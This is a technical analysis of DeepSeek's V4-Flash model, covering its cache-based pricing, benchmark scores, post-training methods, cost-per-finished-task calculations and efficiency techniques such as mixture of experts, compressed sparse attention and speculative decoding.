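- It can store the window only at regular intervals. A later request loads the nearest saved window and recomputes the tokens after it. Longer intervals save space but require more computation.

- It can store none of them and rebuild the window each time. Each of V4-Flash's 43 layers depends on 128 tokens in the layer below, so this means recomputing 43 × 128 tokens, or about 5,500.

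With the last option, the model would process about 7,500 tokens on each later call in the 50-call session, instead of 2,000. Without a cache, it would process 70,000 on average. DeepSeek chooses among the three options according to the deployment.

The sliding window also affects what customers pay. DeepSeek's 2024 system stored text in units of 64 tokens, so it should have been able to match almost any shared beginning. A request must now match a whole saved stretch of text, which DeepSeek attributes to the window. Under this rule, the second question about the financial report costs full price.

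The main drawback of disks is that they are slow to read. Wu and colleagues found that agent work left processors idle until saved results arrived over the storage network. Their system, DualPath, also loads data through otherwise unused connections, and it nearly doubled the work the same machines could handle.

Companies that run models themselves may not be able to copy DeepSeek's savings. *Tutti* (2026) tested the small model Llama3-8B on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and found that loading saved results from disk could take longer than computing them again. *TripleKV* (2026), which also used vLLM, found that up to 76% of requests had to wait for the disk before producing their first token. Tools often ran for so long that the software had already moved the agent's saved results out of fast memory. V4-Flash's small cache should ease the problem, but repeated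 input may still cost a company that hosts the model more than a fiftieth as much as new input.

### Estimating a month's bill

A developer can estimate the monthly cost from a sample of real work:

1. Run at least a few dozen typical sessions, including some of the longest. Leave in the normal pauses, because sessions without them rarely run into an expired cache.

2. Record the token counts that come back with each response. DeepSeek reports cached input as `prompt_cache_hit_tokens` and new input as `prompt_cache_miss_tokens`.

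3. Add up the counts for all requests, then divide the cached input by the total input to get the hit rate. Averaging the percentages from each request gives too much weight to short early calls. In the 50-call session it would give 94.5% instead of 96.6%, and an estimate about a quarter too high.

4. Work out the average token counts per session, put them into the formula with the current prices, and multiply by the number of sessions expected in the month.

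A company that runs 1,000 such sessions on each of 22 working days would have paid about $880 a month at launch prices. It would have paid $1,700 if the discount on cached input had been 90%, and $10,900 without caching. At the off-peak prices that DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed in September, the total is about $1,800.

Some hosts don't cache input, so this is worth checking first. A reply on Microsoft Learn explained that Azure offered DeepSeek's V4-Pro without caching, so the count of cached tokens stayed at zero however often a customer repeated the same text. A cost estimate based on DeepSeek's own API would have been far too low for Azure.

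A high hit rate on the first call of a test session is another warning sign. It usually means the developer has run the same test before and the cached results are still on DeepSeek's disks. Real customers with new tasks won't get that benefit, except on the instructions those tasks share. Lumer and colleagues waited more than 24 hours between test conditions to avoid this problem, but DeepSeek can keep cached results for days, so using new tasks is safer than a long wait.

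If the hit rate drops suddenly after a software update, the update probably changed the instructions or the tools. If the rate is lower in daily use than in the test, the likely causes are longer pauses and agents that start at the same moment. DeepSeek needs a few seconds to save new text, so if ten agents start together, it may charge the full price for the same opening text ten times.

The estimate can also be too low even when the hit rate is right. One session of 200 calls costs about as much as six sessions of 50, so a few very long sessions can raise the bill well above a forecast based on the typical session. Longer reasoning also raises the bill, since output already accounts for 35% of the cost in the example.

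Measured token counts give a better estimate of an agent's bill than a published average price. yage.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) gives a blended launch price of about 6 cents per million tokens, assuming 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. The 50-call session is about 95% cached input, 3% new input and 1% output, so its average price is just over 1 cent per million. At the blended price, the session would appear to cost 21 cents, five times its actual cost.

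## What the low price buys

V4-Flash scored 50 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten points more than its April preview and six more than the preview of V4-Pro, which has over five times as many parameters. It tied with Gemini 3.6 Flash and was one point behind GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.2 and Muse Spark 1.1, seven behind Kimi K3, and at least nine behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

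One point on the Index corresponds to roughly one more task right in every hundred, averaged over the nine evaluations. The leading American models therefore got about nine more tasks right in every hundred than V4-Flash, at 60 to 100 times the cost. Among the 162 models in V4-Flash's price band, the median score was 17, and Artificial Analysis ranked only one model above V4-Flash.

### Where the ten points came from

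V4-Flash improved on all nine evaluations, but most of the gain came from agent work. The last column of the table shows each change multiplied by the evaluation's weight. The April figures come from subtracting the published gains, so they may be off by a point.

| Evaluation | April preview | V4-Flash | Points added to the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1,189 | 1,559 | 3.7 |
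| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 62% | 79% | 2.7 |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 23% | 31% | 1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 37% | 0.6 |
| CritPt (physics research) | 8% | 17% | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 96% | 84% | 0.5 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 45% | 50% | 0.4 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 63% | 66% | 0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 0.1 |
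| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 37% | 37% | 0.0 |

The contributions add up to 9.8 points, 7.5 of them from the first three rows. So a company that wants an agent gained far more from the July release than one that wants answers to questions.

GDPval-AA uses an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. A panel of three AI models compares two sets of finished files without knowing which model made them and picks the better set. On the usual Elo scale, V4-Flash's 370-point lead over the April preview means its work would win about 89% of the time. It would beat GLM-5.2's work 57% of the time and Kimi K3's 32% of the time.

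Even the April preview scored above 1,000, the level Artificial Analysis set for human experts on this scale. That is weak evidence that either model can replace a professional, because the judges are AI models comparing finished files, and an error that would cause trouble in a real office may not count much against a file. The banking test is stricter because the model must leave the customer's account in the correct state, and V4-Flash failed more than two thirds of those tasks.

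### Facts the model does not know

Retraining did not improve V4-Flash's factual knowledge. The model answered 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, the same as the April preview. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered falsely instead of declining, was 84%. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 37 right and 53 wrong, and declined about 10. The April preview got about 60 wrong and declined 3.

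An 84% rate was not unusual in mid-2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was at 85% and Mistral Medium 3.5 at 82%. It is still a serious weakness in a model that answers customers from memory. *DeepSeek-V4* says the preview scored lower than V4-Pro on knowledge tests because it has fewer parameters. The July release has the same number of parameters as the preview.

The official V4-Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42.7% to 60.0% when it could use tools, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). V4-Flash probably benefits similarly from having a source to consult, but supplying documents doesn't guarantee a correct answer. V4-Flash got a third of the questions wrong on AA-LCR, where the answer is in the documents that come with the question.

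### Web pages, waiting times and a second evaluator

Arena ranks models by people's votes, so its results don't depend on AI judges. In its front-end coding ranking, developers compare two models' versions of the same web page or app and choose the better one without knowing which model made which. IT之家 reported that V4-Flash entered in seventh place, and third among open-weights models, with 1,586 points. It was 121 points ahead of the V4-Pro preview and 154 ahead of the April preview. The 154-point lead implies that developers would prefer its work to the April preview's about 71% of the time. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives 1,577 points and the same ranks, and scores normally shift slightly as votes come in. V4-Flash ran at high effort, one level below the maximum that Artificial Analysis used.

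V4-Flash generates text quickly, but its outputs are long. The same newsletter gives its speed as 122.7 tokens per second, compared with 78.1 for the official V4-Pro. V4-Flash would therefore take 81 seconds to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and the user sees no answer until the reasoning ends.

DeepSeek (2026) retired V4-Flash from its own API on 10 September, so later measurements are of other companies' servers. In November Artificial Analysis measured 141 tokens per second and a 23-second wait for the first word of the answer. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a median wait of 44 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for open-weights models of similar size. The wait evidently varies a good deal by host and day.

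Vals AI, another company that tests models, gave V4-Flash 64% at high effort on its index of practical work, which put it 14th of 42 models. Each test cost 6 cents, twice Artificial Analysis's figure for a different set of tasks, and took about 14 minutes on average. V4-Flash ranked anywhere from 11th of 132 models to 92nd of 130 on the individual benchmarks, so its overall rank is a poor guide to how well it does any one kind of work.

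### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek published results on nine agent benchmarks, with four other models for comparison. NVIDIA reproduces the full table. The scores are percentages, and the rows are ordered from the largest gain since April to the smallest.

| Benchmark | April preview | V4-Flash | Gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | V4-Pro preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 | 47.1 | 58.0 | 46.2 | 12.8 |
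| CyberGym | 38.7 | 76.7 | 38.0 | 83.1 | – | 52.7 |
| DSBench-Hard | 25.8 | 59.6 | 33.8 | 71.7 | 54.5 | 31.1 |
| DSBench-FullStack | 37.0 | 68.7 | 31.7 | 71.6 | 61.8 | 41.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 20.9 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 70.3 | 20.6 | 76.2 | 59.9 | 55.9 |
| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 54.2 | 14.8 | 69.7 | 48.9 | 38.5 |
| AutomationBench (public tasks) | 10.8 | 25.1 | 14.3 | 27.2 | 12.9 | 12.8 |
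| Agents' Last Exam | 15.8 | 25.2 | 9.4 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 16.5 |

The most striking change was on DeepSWE, a set of difficult software problems, where V4-Flash's score rose from 7.3% to 54.4%. Its average across all nine benchmarks rose from 32% to 57%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored higher on every one, by half a point on Agents' Last Exam and by more than 15 points on NL2Repo, which requires a model to write a whole code repository.

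DeepSeek's model card calls V4-Flash "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available", which goes too far. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's older model by then, and the table leaves out Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the two DSBench rows, because DeepSeek built those tests for internal use.

Small differences in the table mean little. In August DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4-Flash that could also read images. It described the new version's text abilities as on a par with the original's, but reported scores about five points higher on DeepSWE (59.3%) and about four points higher on DSBench-Hard (63.6%). By that standard, V4-Flash was also on a par with Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE.

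### Why DeepSeek reports 82.7 and Artificial Analysis 79

A model can't open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. DeepSeek set the model to maximum effort and ran its coding tests in the minimal mode of its own DeepSeek Harness, which provides only a command line and a file editor. Artificial Analysis ran the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and allowed up to 250 rounds of planning and at least two hours per task.

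The difference of nearly four points equals three tasks out of 89, so chance could explain some of it. The harness probably explains some as well. The two companies reported almost the same score for the April preview, 61.8% and about 62%, but for the official V4-Pro in August, DeepSeek reported 87.9% and Artificial Analysis 78.7%. DeepSeek may have trained its newer models on tasks in its own harness, which would give them an advantage there, but it hasn't said so.

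*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* lists 82.7% among the findings of independent evaluators, but the figure is DeepSeek's. The independent result is 79%.

Other test conditions can matter more than the harness. Vals AI measured 54.7% for the official V4-Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* attributes the low score to an internal harness, but Vals AI says it used Terminus 2 with the standard settings. If that is accurate, it and Artificial Analysis used the same harness and still differed by 24 points on the same model, which is more than V4-Flash gained in July. Time limits are a likely cause. Artificial Analysis allows far more time than most tasks need, and a model that reasons at length could run out of time under stricter limits. The effort setting may also have differed.

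DeepSeek released its harness as open source in August, so customers can run V4-Flash under the conditions that produced the 82.7% score. Customers who plan to use different software should test the model there, because its score may differ from the published one.

### How post-training can raise agent scores this much

DeepSeek achieved these gains by repeating only the post-training. The paper on the preview models describes the April round, and the method used there helps explain how a second round could improve the model so much.

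DeepSeek began with one base model trained on 32 trillion tokens of text. It made copies and trained each to specialize in one field, such as mathematics, coding or agent work. Each specialist first learned to imitate good examples from its field, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

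DeepSeek's method for this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the rest of the group. In the standard form of the method, attempt *i* with score *r* receives the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose a coding specialist tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. With a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each successful attempt gets +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. This works well for agents, because a program can often check automatically whether the code runs or the account is in the right state. It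 requires a task of suitable difficulty, though. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

DeepSeek then combined the specialists, more than ten of them, into a single model through on-policy distillation. The combined model, the student, writes its own answer to a task. The specialist for that field acts as the teacher, and training moves the student towards what the teacher would have written. The quantity that training reduces is the reverse KL divergence:

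$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\log \frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right]$$

Here *y* is a text the student generates, and π<sub>S</sub>(*y*) and π<sub>T</sub>(*y*) are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to it. The value is large when the student often generates text that the teacher would almost never generate. Because the student trains on its own text, it gets corrections in the situations its mistakes lead to. An agent trained only to imitate perfect examples would never learn what to do after running the wrong command.

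A small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the share of long tasks a model finishes. If a task takes 50 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of tasks. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 78%. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's scores on DeepSWE would correspond to a rise from about 95% to 99% per step. The calculation is only illustrative, because real agents can notice and undo some mistakes, but it shows why scores on agent tasks could rise so steeply while those on single questions hardly moved.

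The independent results fit this explanation. Post-training can teach a model to check its work, call tools correctly and keep going after an error, but it adds few facts, and V4-Flash's factual accuracy stayed at 37%. The official V4-Pro, which came out two weeks later, scored 53 on the Index when V4-Flash had 52 on a slightly revised version. So V4-Flash's disadvantage on hard agent tasks in April probably came largely from its training and only partly from its size.

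For the July round, DeepSeek gave no details of the data, the specialists or the amount of reinforcement learning. When it announced the successor, V4.1-Flash, in September, DeepSeek credited larger-scale reinforcement learning and new methods for the initial training. An obvious guess is that the July round also used more reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

The improvement must be at least partly general, because V4-Flash also doubled its score on CritPt, which keeps its answers private, and developers on Arena preferred its web pages by a wide margin. DeepSeek may still have trained the model to do well on Terminal-Bench and the GDPval tasks, which are public and account for most of the Index gain.

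The expensive models do seem to have an advantage on harder tests. In September Artificial Analysis published version 4.3 of the Index, with harder command-line tasks and more private questions. The official V4-Pro scored 36 on it, against 38 for Luna, 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50 for Claude Fable 5. In August V4-Pro had been a point ahead of Luna and about 10 points behind the best proprietary models. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, and the announcement doesn't include a score for V4-Flash, but V4-Flash had been so close to V4-Pro that it probably dropped relative to the other models too.

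### The cost of a finished task

On the day of the release Willison suggested that V4-Flash might offer the most intelligence for the money. For a business, the cost of checking the work counts too. If someone checks every attempt and the model tries again after each failure, then

$$\text{cost per finished task} = \frac{m + c}{s}$$

where *m* is what the model costs per attempt, *c* is the cost of checking an attempt, and *s* is the success rate. Dividing by *s* allows for the retries, since a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average.

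This example uses costs from the August comparison and invented success rates. The cheap model costs $0.03 per attempt, like V4-Flash, and succeeds 50% of the time. The expensive one costs $3.15 per attempt, like Claude Fable 5, and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Cheap model, per finished task | Expensive model, per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.06 | $5.25 |
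| $1 | $2.06 | $6.92 |
| $5 | $10.06 | $13.58 |
| $15.57 | $31.20 | $31.20 |
| $30 | $60.06 | $55.25 |

The expensive model is the better choice once each check costs more than about $15.60, roughly half an hour's work for an employee who costs $30 an hour. Few people spend that long checking a short summary, but checking a contract or a change to important software can easily take half an hour.

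The general formula for the break-even point, with 1 for the cheap model and 2 for the expensive one, is

$$c^* = \frac{s_1 m_2 - s_2 m_1}{s_2 - s_1}$$

Success rates affect the break-even point far more than V4-Flash's price does. If the cheap model succeeded only 20% of the time and the expensive one still succeeded 60% of the time, the break-even point would fall to $1.53, or three minutes of the employee's time. The rise in V4-Flash's cost to 11 cents per task in late August would lower the original break-even point only from $15.57 to $15.09.

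Luna costs only 5 cents per task, so a slightly lower success rate can cancel V4-Flash's price advantage. If V4-Flash succeeded 50% of the time and Luna 51%, Luna would be the better buy if checking each result cost more than 97 cents. Buyers who have people check the results should choose between these two models on quality and mostly ignore the price.

The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. That is often wrong, because a model that has misunderstood a task is likely to misunderstand it again. In the extreme case the cheap model can do half of the tasks and never the other half, and retrying is a waste of money. Suppose instead that an employee does the task after one failed attempt, at a cost of *h*. The total is then

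$$m + c + (1 - s)h$$

With the same costs and success rates, the expensive model saves the employee from doing one task in ten by hand and costs $3.12 more per task, so it is worth using if doing a task by hand costs more than $31.20, regardless of what checking costs.

A company can also try the cheap model first and send only the tasks it fails to the expensive one. Suppose the expensive model can do everything the cheap one can, plus another 10% of all tasks. Each task then costs $0.03 for the first attempt and, half the time, another $3.15 for the second, an average of about $1.61. The company finishes the same 60% of tasks as it would with the expensive model alone, at about half the model cost. It also has to check an average of 1.5 attempts per task instead of one, so this saves money only if each check costs less than about $3.10.

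All these calculations assume that the check catches every failure. If it misses one in ten, 9% of the results the company accepts from the cheap model are wrong, compared with 6% from the expensive one. If a wrong result costs $100, that difference adds $2.84 to the real cost of each result accepted from the cheap model.

The formula doesn't apply when a failed attempt does damage, such as when a banking agent changes the wrong account. The formula also leaves out time. At Vals AI's average of 14 minutes per test, two attempts take almost half an hour.

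Buyers have to measure the success rates on their own tasks, and a small trial is not enough to distinguish 50% from 60%. With 100 tasks per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way. Detecting a real ten-point difference reliably takes nearly 400 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if both models do the same ones. At the August costs, 400 tasks would come to $12 with V4-Flash and $1,260 with Fable 5, not counting the cost of checking the results.

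## Why the model needs so little computation

V4-Flash needs fewer than 30 billion arithmetic operations to generate a token when the text before it is short. A conventional model with as many parameters would need more than 550 billion. V4-Flash also stores long texts in a condensed form, so one machine can serve more customers at once, and DeepSeek's software keeps the chips busy. Most of the details come from *DeepSeek-V4* and apply to the July release, which has the same structure as the April preview.

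### Using 13 billion parameters out of 284 billion

V4-Flash processes each token in 43 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on the current token alone. The feed-forward part is one large block of weights in an ordinary model, but in V4-Flash it consists of 257 small blocks called experts. Each token goes through one expert that all tokens share and only six of the other 256. A router scores those 256 and selects the six highest, except in the first three layers, where a fixed rule selects the six according to which token it is.

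Each expert has three weight matrices of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, or about 25 million parameters. The experts together have 278 billion parameters, 98% of the model. Each token is processed by seven experts in each of the 43 layers, which uses 7.6 billion parameters, and attention and the other shared parts bring the total to 13 billion. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 26 billion operations, not counting attention to earlier text. DeepSeek's V3.2 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, so by the same count it needs 74 billion operations.

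DeepSeek also made attention smaller. Attention produces 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, and the layer has to reduce them to 4,096. Doing this in one step would take 134 million parameters. V4-Flash first shrinks the numbers in eight groups and then combines the results, which takes 67 million. Over 43 layers, this saves almost 3 billion active parameters.

A mixture of experts reduces computation much more than it reduces memory use. The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so a provider has to keep all 284 billion parameters loaded.

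The saving also depends on how many requests a provider handles at once. A chip has to read an expert's weights from memory before using them, and for a single token the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. If the router's choices were random, 100 tokens processed together would need 91% of the experts in a layer, and each would handle only two or three tokens. With 2,000 tokens, each expert would handle about 47 for about the same amount of reading. A provider as busy as DeepSeek therefore gets much more work from its machines than a company that runs V4-Flash for a small staff.

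### Why long texts are expensive for an ordinary model

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every token before it and takes a weighted average of what they contain:

$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s}\,v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r)}$$

*t* is the position of the current token, and *s* and *r* each range over the positions up to and including *t*. The query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v* are lists of numbers that the model computes from each token. The weight *a* is large when the query and the key match well, and *o* is the result. This simplified form leaves out a scaling factor and shows only one attention head, while real models run many in parallel.

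At the end of a million-token text, each new token requires a million comparisons per layer, or 43 million in a model with 43 layers. The total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

The keys and values also fill the KV cache. In a common set-up, each layer stores eight pairs of keys and values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 16 bits. That takes 4 kilobytes per token in each layer. For a million tokens and 43 layers, the cache takes 176 gigabytes, more than the V4-Flash download.

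### Compressed Sparse Attention

V4-Flash replaces ordinary attention with two cheaper methods in alternating layers. Compressed Sparse Attention, or CSA, merges every *m* = 4 tokens into one cache entry and then reads only the entries most relevant to the current token. The merging formula is

$$c_i = \sum_{j \in B_i} w_{i,j} \odot e_j$$

where *e<sub>j</sub>* is the uncompressed entry for token *j*, a list of 512 numbers, and *B<sub>i</sub>* is the block of tokens that go into compressed entry *c<sub>i</sub>*. The weights *w<sub>i,j</sub>* are also a list of 512 numbers, and the symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. The model computes the weights from the tokens' content and their positions in the block, and at each of the 512 places they add up to 1. An entry is therefore a weighted average that can take some features mostly from one token and others from its neighbour.

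In the full version, each entry draws on eight tokens, its own four and the four before them. This overlap softens the boundaries between blocks, but the cache still stores only one entry for every four tokens.

A small component called the lightning indexer then scores every compressed entry:

$$I_{t,i} = \sum_{h=1}^{64} g_{t,h}\,\max(0,\; r_{t,h} \cdot u_i)$$

*I<sub>t,i</sub>* is the score of entry *i* for the current token *t*. The index key *u<sub>i</sub>* is a shorter, 128-number summary of the same block. Each of the indexer's 64 heads, numbered *h*, computes a query *r<sub>t,h</sub>* from the current token, and *g<sub>t,h</sub>* sets how much that head counts. The maximum with zero discards negative matches.

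The model keeps the *k* = 512 entries with the highest scores:

$$S_t = \{\, i : I_{t,i} \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest scores} \,\}$$

It then applies ordinary attention to the entries in *S<sub>t</sub>*. Each entry serves as both key and value, and all 64 attention heads share it, which saves more memory.

The indexer still has to score every entry, so its work grows with the length of the text. Scoring takes little computation because the index keys are short and the indexer calculates with 4-bit numbers.

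### Heavily Compressed Attention and the recent window

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) uses the same kind of weighted average but merges each group of *m′* = 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. This leaves few enough entries that the model attends to all of them without an indexer.

An average of 128 tokens can't preserve their exact wording. The CSA layers can supply details from a few places, while the HCA layers give a rough view of the whole text. The two kinds of layer alternate, so each can build on the other's output.

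On their own, both methods would miss some of the tokens just before the current one. A model must not have access to later tokens while it learns to predict them, so a token can only use blocks that ended before its own block began. With HCA, the last token in a block would have no access to the 127 tokens before it, which are often the most relevant ones. V4-Flash therefore also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed in every layer. The first two layers use only these tokens, and the other layers use them together with the compressed entries.

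### A million tokens, worked through

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the values of *m*, *m′* and *k*, and *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026), an outside paper on serving such models, counts 21 CSA layers and 20 HCA layers. For a text of one million tokens, they give the following numbers per layer:

| Type of layer | Number of layers | Compressed entries stored | Entries scored by the indexer | Entries read, including the window |
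|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| CSA | 21 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 640 |
| HCA | 20 | 7,812 | 0 | 7,940 |

A CSA layer reads 512 of its 250,000 compressed entries, or 0.2%. Over all 43 layers, attention reads about 172,000 entries for each new token, while ordinary attention would read 43 million. The indexer also scores 5.25 million index keys, so finding the relevant entries takes more operations than reading them.

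### What DeepSeek estimated

DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of one million tokens, V4-Flash uses 10% as much computation per token as V3.2 and its KV cache is 7% the size. V3.2 was already efficient on long texts, with an indexer that limits attention to 2,048 selected tokens. But the indexer scores every token separately in each of the model's 61 layers.

The published designs allow a rough check of the 10% figure. The table gives billions of operations per new token, with a 4-bit operation counted as half an 8-bit one and a 16-bit operation as two 8-bit ones. The attention itself is assumed to run at 16 bits.

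| Tokens so far | V4-Flash: parameters | V4-Flash: indexer | V4-Flash: attention | V4-Flash: total | V3.2: total | V4-Flash as a share of V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 26 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 81 | 34% |
| 4,000 | 26 | 0 | 4 | 31 | 148 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 26 | 4 | 8 | 39 | 244 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 43 | 45 | 114 | 1,143 | 10% |

The last row matches DeepSeek's figure. The same method gives 27% for V4-Pro, also as DeepSeek reports, so the company probably calculated its percentages in a similar way. These percentages describe the model's design, and a real server may not match them.

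Most of the reduction in computation at a million tokens comes from the indexer, which accounts for nearly 1,000 billion of V3.2's 1,143 billion operations. V4-Flash runs an indexer in about a third as many layers, on a quarter as many entries, and at half the precision. Together, these changes cut the indexer's work by 96%.

On short prompts, V4-Flash saves about 65% of the computation V3.2 needs, instead of 90%. With only a few hundred tokens there is little earlier text to search, so computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, which is 13 billion for V4-Flash and 37 billion for V3.2. In the 50-call agent session used earlier to work out the cost of caching, the text grows from 20,000 to 118,000 tokens, so the saving would be roughly 80 to 85%.

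### What the smaller cache is worth

A compressed entry takes 576 bytes, because DeepSeek stores 448 of its 512 numbers at 8 bits and uses 16 bits for the other 64, which carry information about position. An index key adds 64 bytes in the CSA layers. Over all layers, the cache grows by about 3.5 kilobytes per token, or 3.5 gigabytes for a million tokens. That is 2% of the 176 gigabytes ordinary attention would need. DeepSeek puts the cache at 7% of the size of V3.2's, which implies about 50 gigabytes for V3.2.

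By the end of the 50-call session, the agent's history takes up about 0.4 gigabytes. A provider with 80 gigabytes of free memory could hold around 190 of these histories at once, compared with 13 on V3.2 and 3 with ordinary attention. Serving more requests simultaneously gives each expert more tokens to process, so the smaller cache also makes the mixture of experts more efficient.

The memory saving appears at much shorter text lengths than the computation saving. The uncompressed window takes a fixed amount of memory, about 3 megabytes, which matters only for short texts. V4-Flash's cache is about 14% the size of V3.2's at 1,000 tokens and about 8% at 10,000 tokens.

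Only the merging and the lower precision shrink the cache. Selecting 512 entries reduces how much the model reads, but the provider has to keep every entry because the next token may need a different 512. *HiSparse* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on two Nvidia B200 chips, with requests of 32,000 input and 8,000 output tokens. At 64 simultaneous requests, V4-Flash produced 600 tokens per second in total. The cache had filled the chips' memory, and new requests waited almost 14 minutes on average for their first token.

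HiSparse keeps the full cache in the server's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than the chip's, and keeps only recently used entries on the chip. That raised the total to 1,257 tokens per second and cut the wait to under three minutes. The researchers stored the cache in a 16-bit format that takes up nearly twice as much space as DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's own servers should reach this limit later.

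Longer texts reduce the number of requests the model can handle at once. *Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) describes a stress test of the July release with 144 requests, each with about 128,000 input and 32,000 output tokens. The standard set-up could handle 25 requests at a time and failed to complete the test. With HiSparse, it handled 71 at a time and finished in 56 minutes. Shrinking the index keys to one bit per number raised the number handled at once to 96 and cut the time to 46 minutes.

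### Whether compression hurts the answers

Merging tokens discards information, and the published results don't isolate how much this reduces performance. Before post-training, V4-Flash scored 44.7% on LongBench-V2, a test of long texts, compared with 40.2% for V3.2. But DeepSeek had also improved the training data, which may have raised the score by more than merging tokens lowered it.

The signs of weakness are clearer at a million tokens. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find particular passages in a very long conversation, the April preview scored 78.7 at maximum effort, compared with 83.5 for V4-Pro and 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro's results were stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined after that. A company that wants to use the full million tokens has reason to test whether the model can find what the company needs.

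### Four-bit weights

V4-Flash stores its experts' weights at 4 bits each. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so each group of 32 weights also shares a scale factor that adjusts their range. The experts take up about 148 gigabytes this way, and would take up 278 at 8 bits.

Rounding a finished model's weights this coarsely can make it less accurate. DeepSeek instead rounded them during post-training, so that the training could compensate for the errors. The model therefore used the same rounded weights in that training as it does in service.

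For now, the benefit of 4-bit weights is in memory. Current chips multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, but they read half as much data for each weight. DeepSeek says future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at this multiplication, but that possible gain played no part in V4-Flash's launch price.

DeepSeek also reduced the precision of the indexer's scores from 32 to 16 bits. By its measurements, this doubled the speed of the selection step, which still found 99.7% of the entries.

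### Hiding the time spent on communication

A provider usually spreads the experts over several chips. In each layer, the system sends every token to the chips that hold its six experts, the experts do their calculations in two steps, and the system sends the results back. If the chips wait for all the data to arrive before calculating, they are idle part of the time.

DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, called waves. While one wave is calculating, the tokens for the next wave are being sent out and the results from the previous wave are being sent back. DeepSeek found that communication takes less time than calculation within a layer, so nearly all the communication can happen during the calculation.

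The method also reduces the need for expensive connections between chips. An expert in V4-Flash performs about 50 million operations on each token, and the token and its result take up about 12 kilobytes, which works out to roughly 4,100 operations per byte. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second would therefore need a connection of about 244 gigabytes per second, and a faster connection would not help.

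DeepSeek tested this overlap on Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. By its own measurements, ordinary workloads ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as on well-optimized software without the overlap, and work that needs especially quick responses ran up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek published the code for Nvidia chips, so others can repeat those tests, but the paper doesn't mention a release of the Huawei code.

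### Drafting several tokens ahead

A language model normally runs all its layers once for every token it writes. Much of the time this takes is spent reading weights from memory, so checking several proposed tokens together takes little longer than generating one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass.

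DeepSeek's version is DSpark, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, describe in detail. The draft model proposes up to five tokens. The large model accepts each one with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x)}{d(x)}\right)$$

where *x* is the proposed token, and *p(x)* and *d(x)* are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model assign to it. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and the large model supplies the correct token. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token of its own. This rule gives every possible text the same probability as it would have without drafting, so DSpark doesn't affect the quality of the answers.

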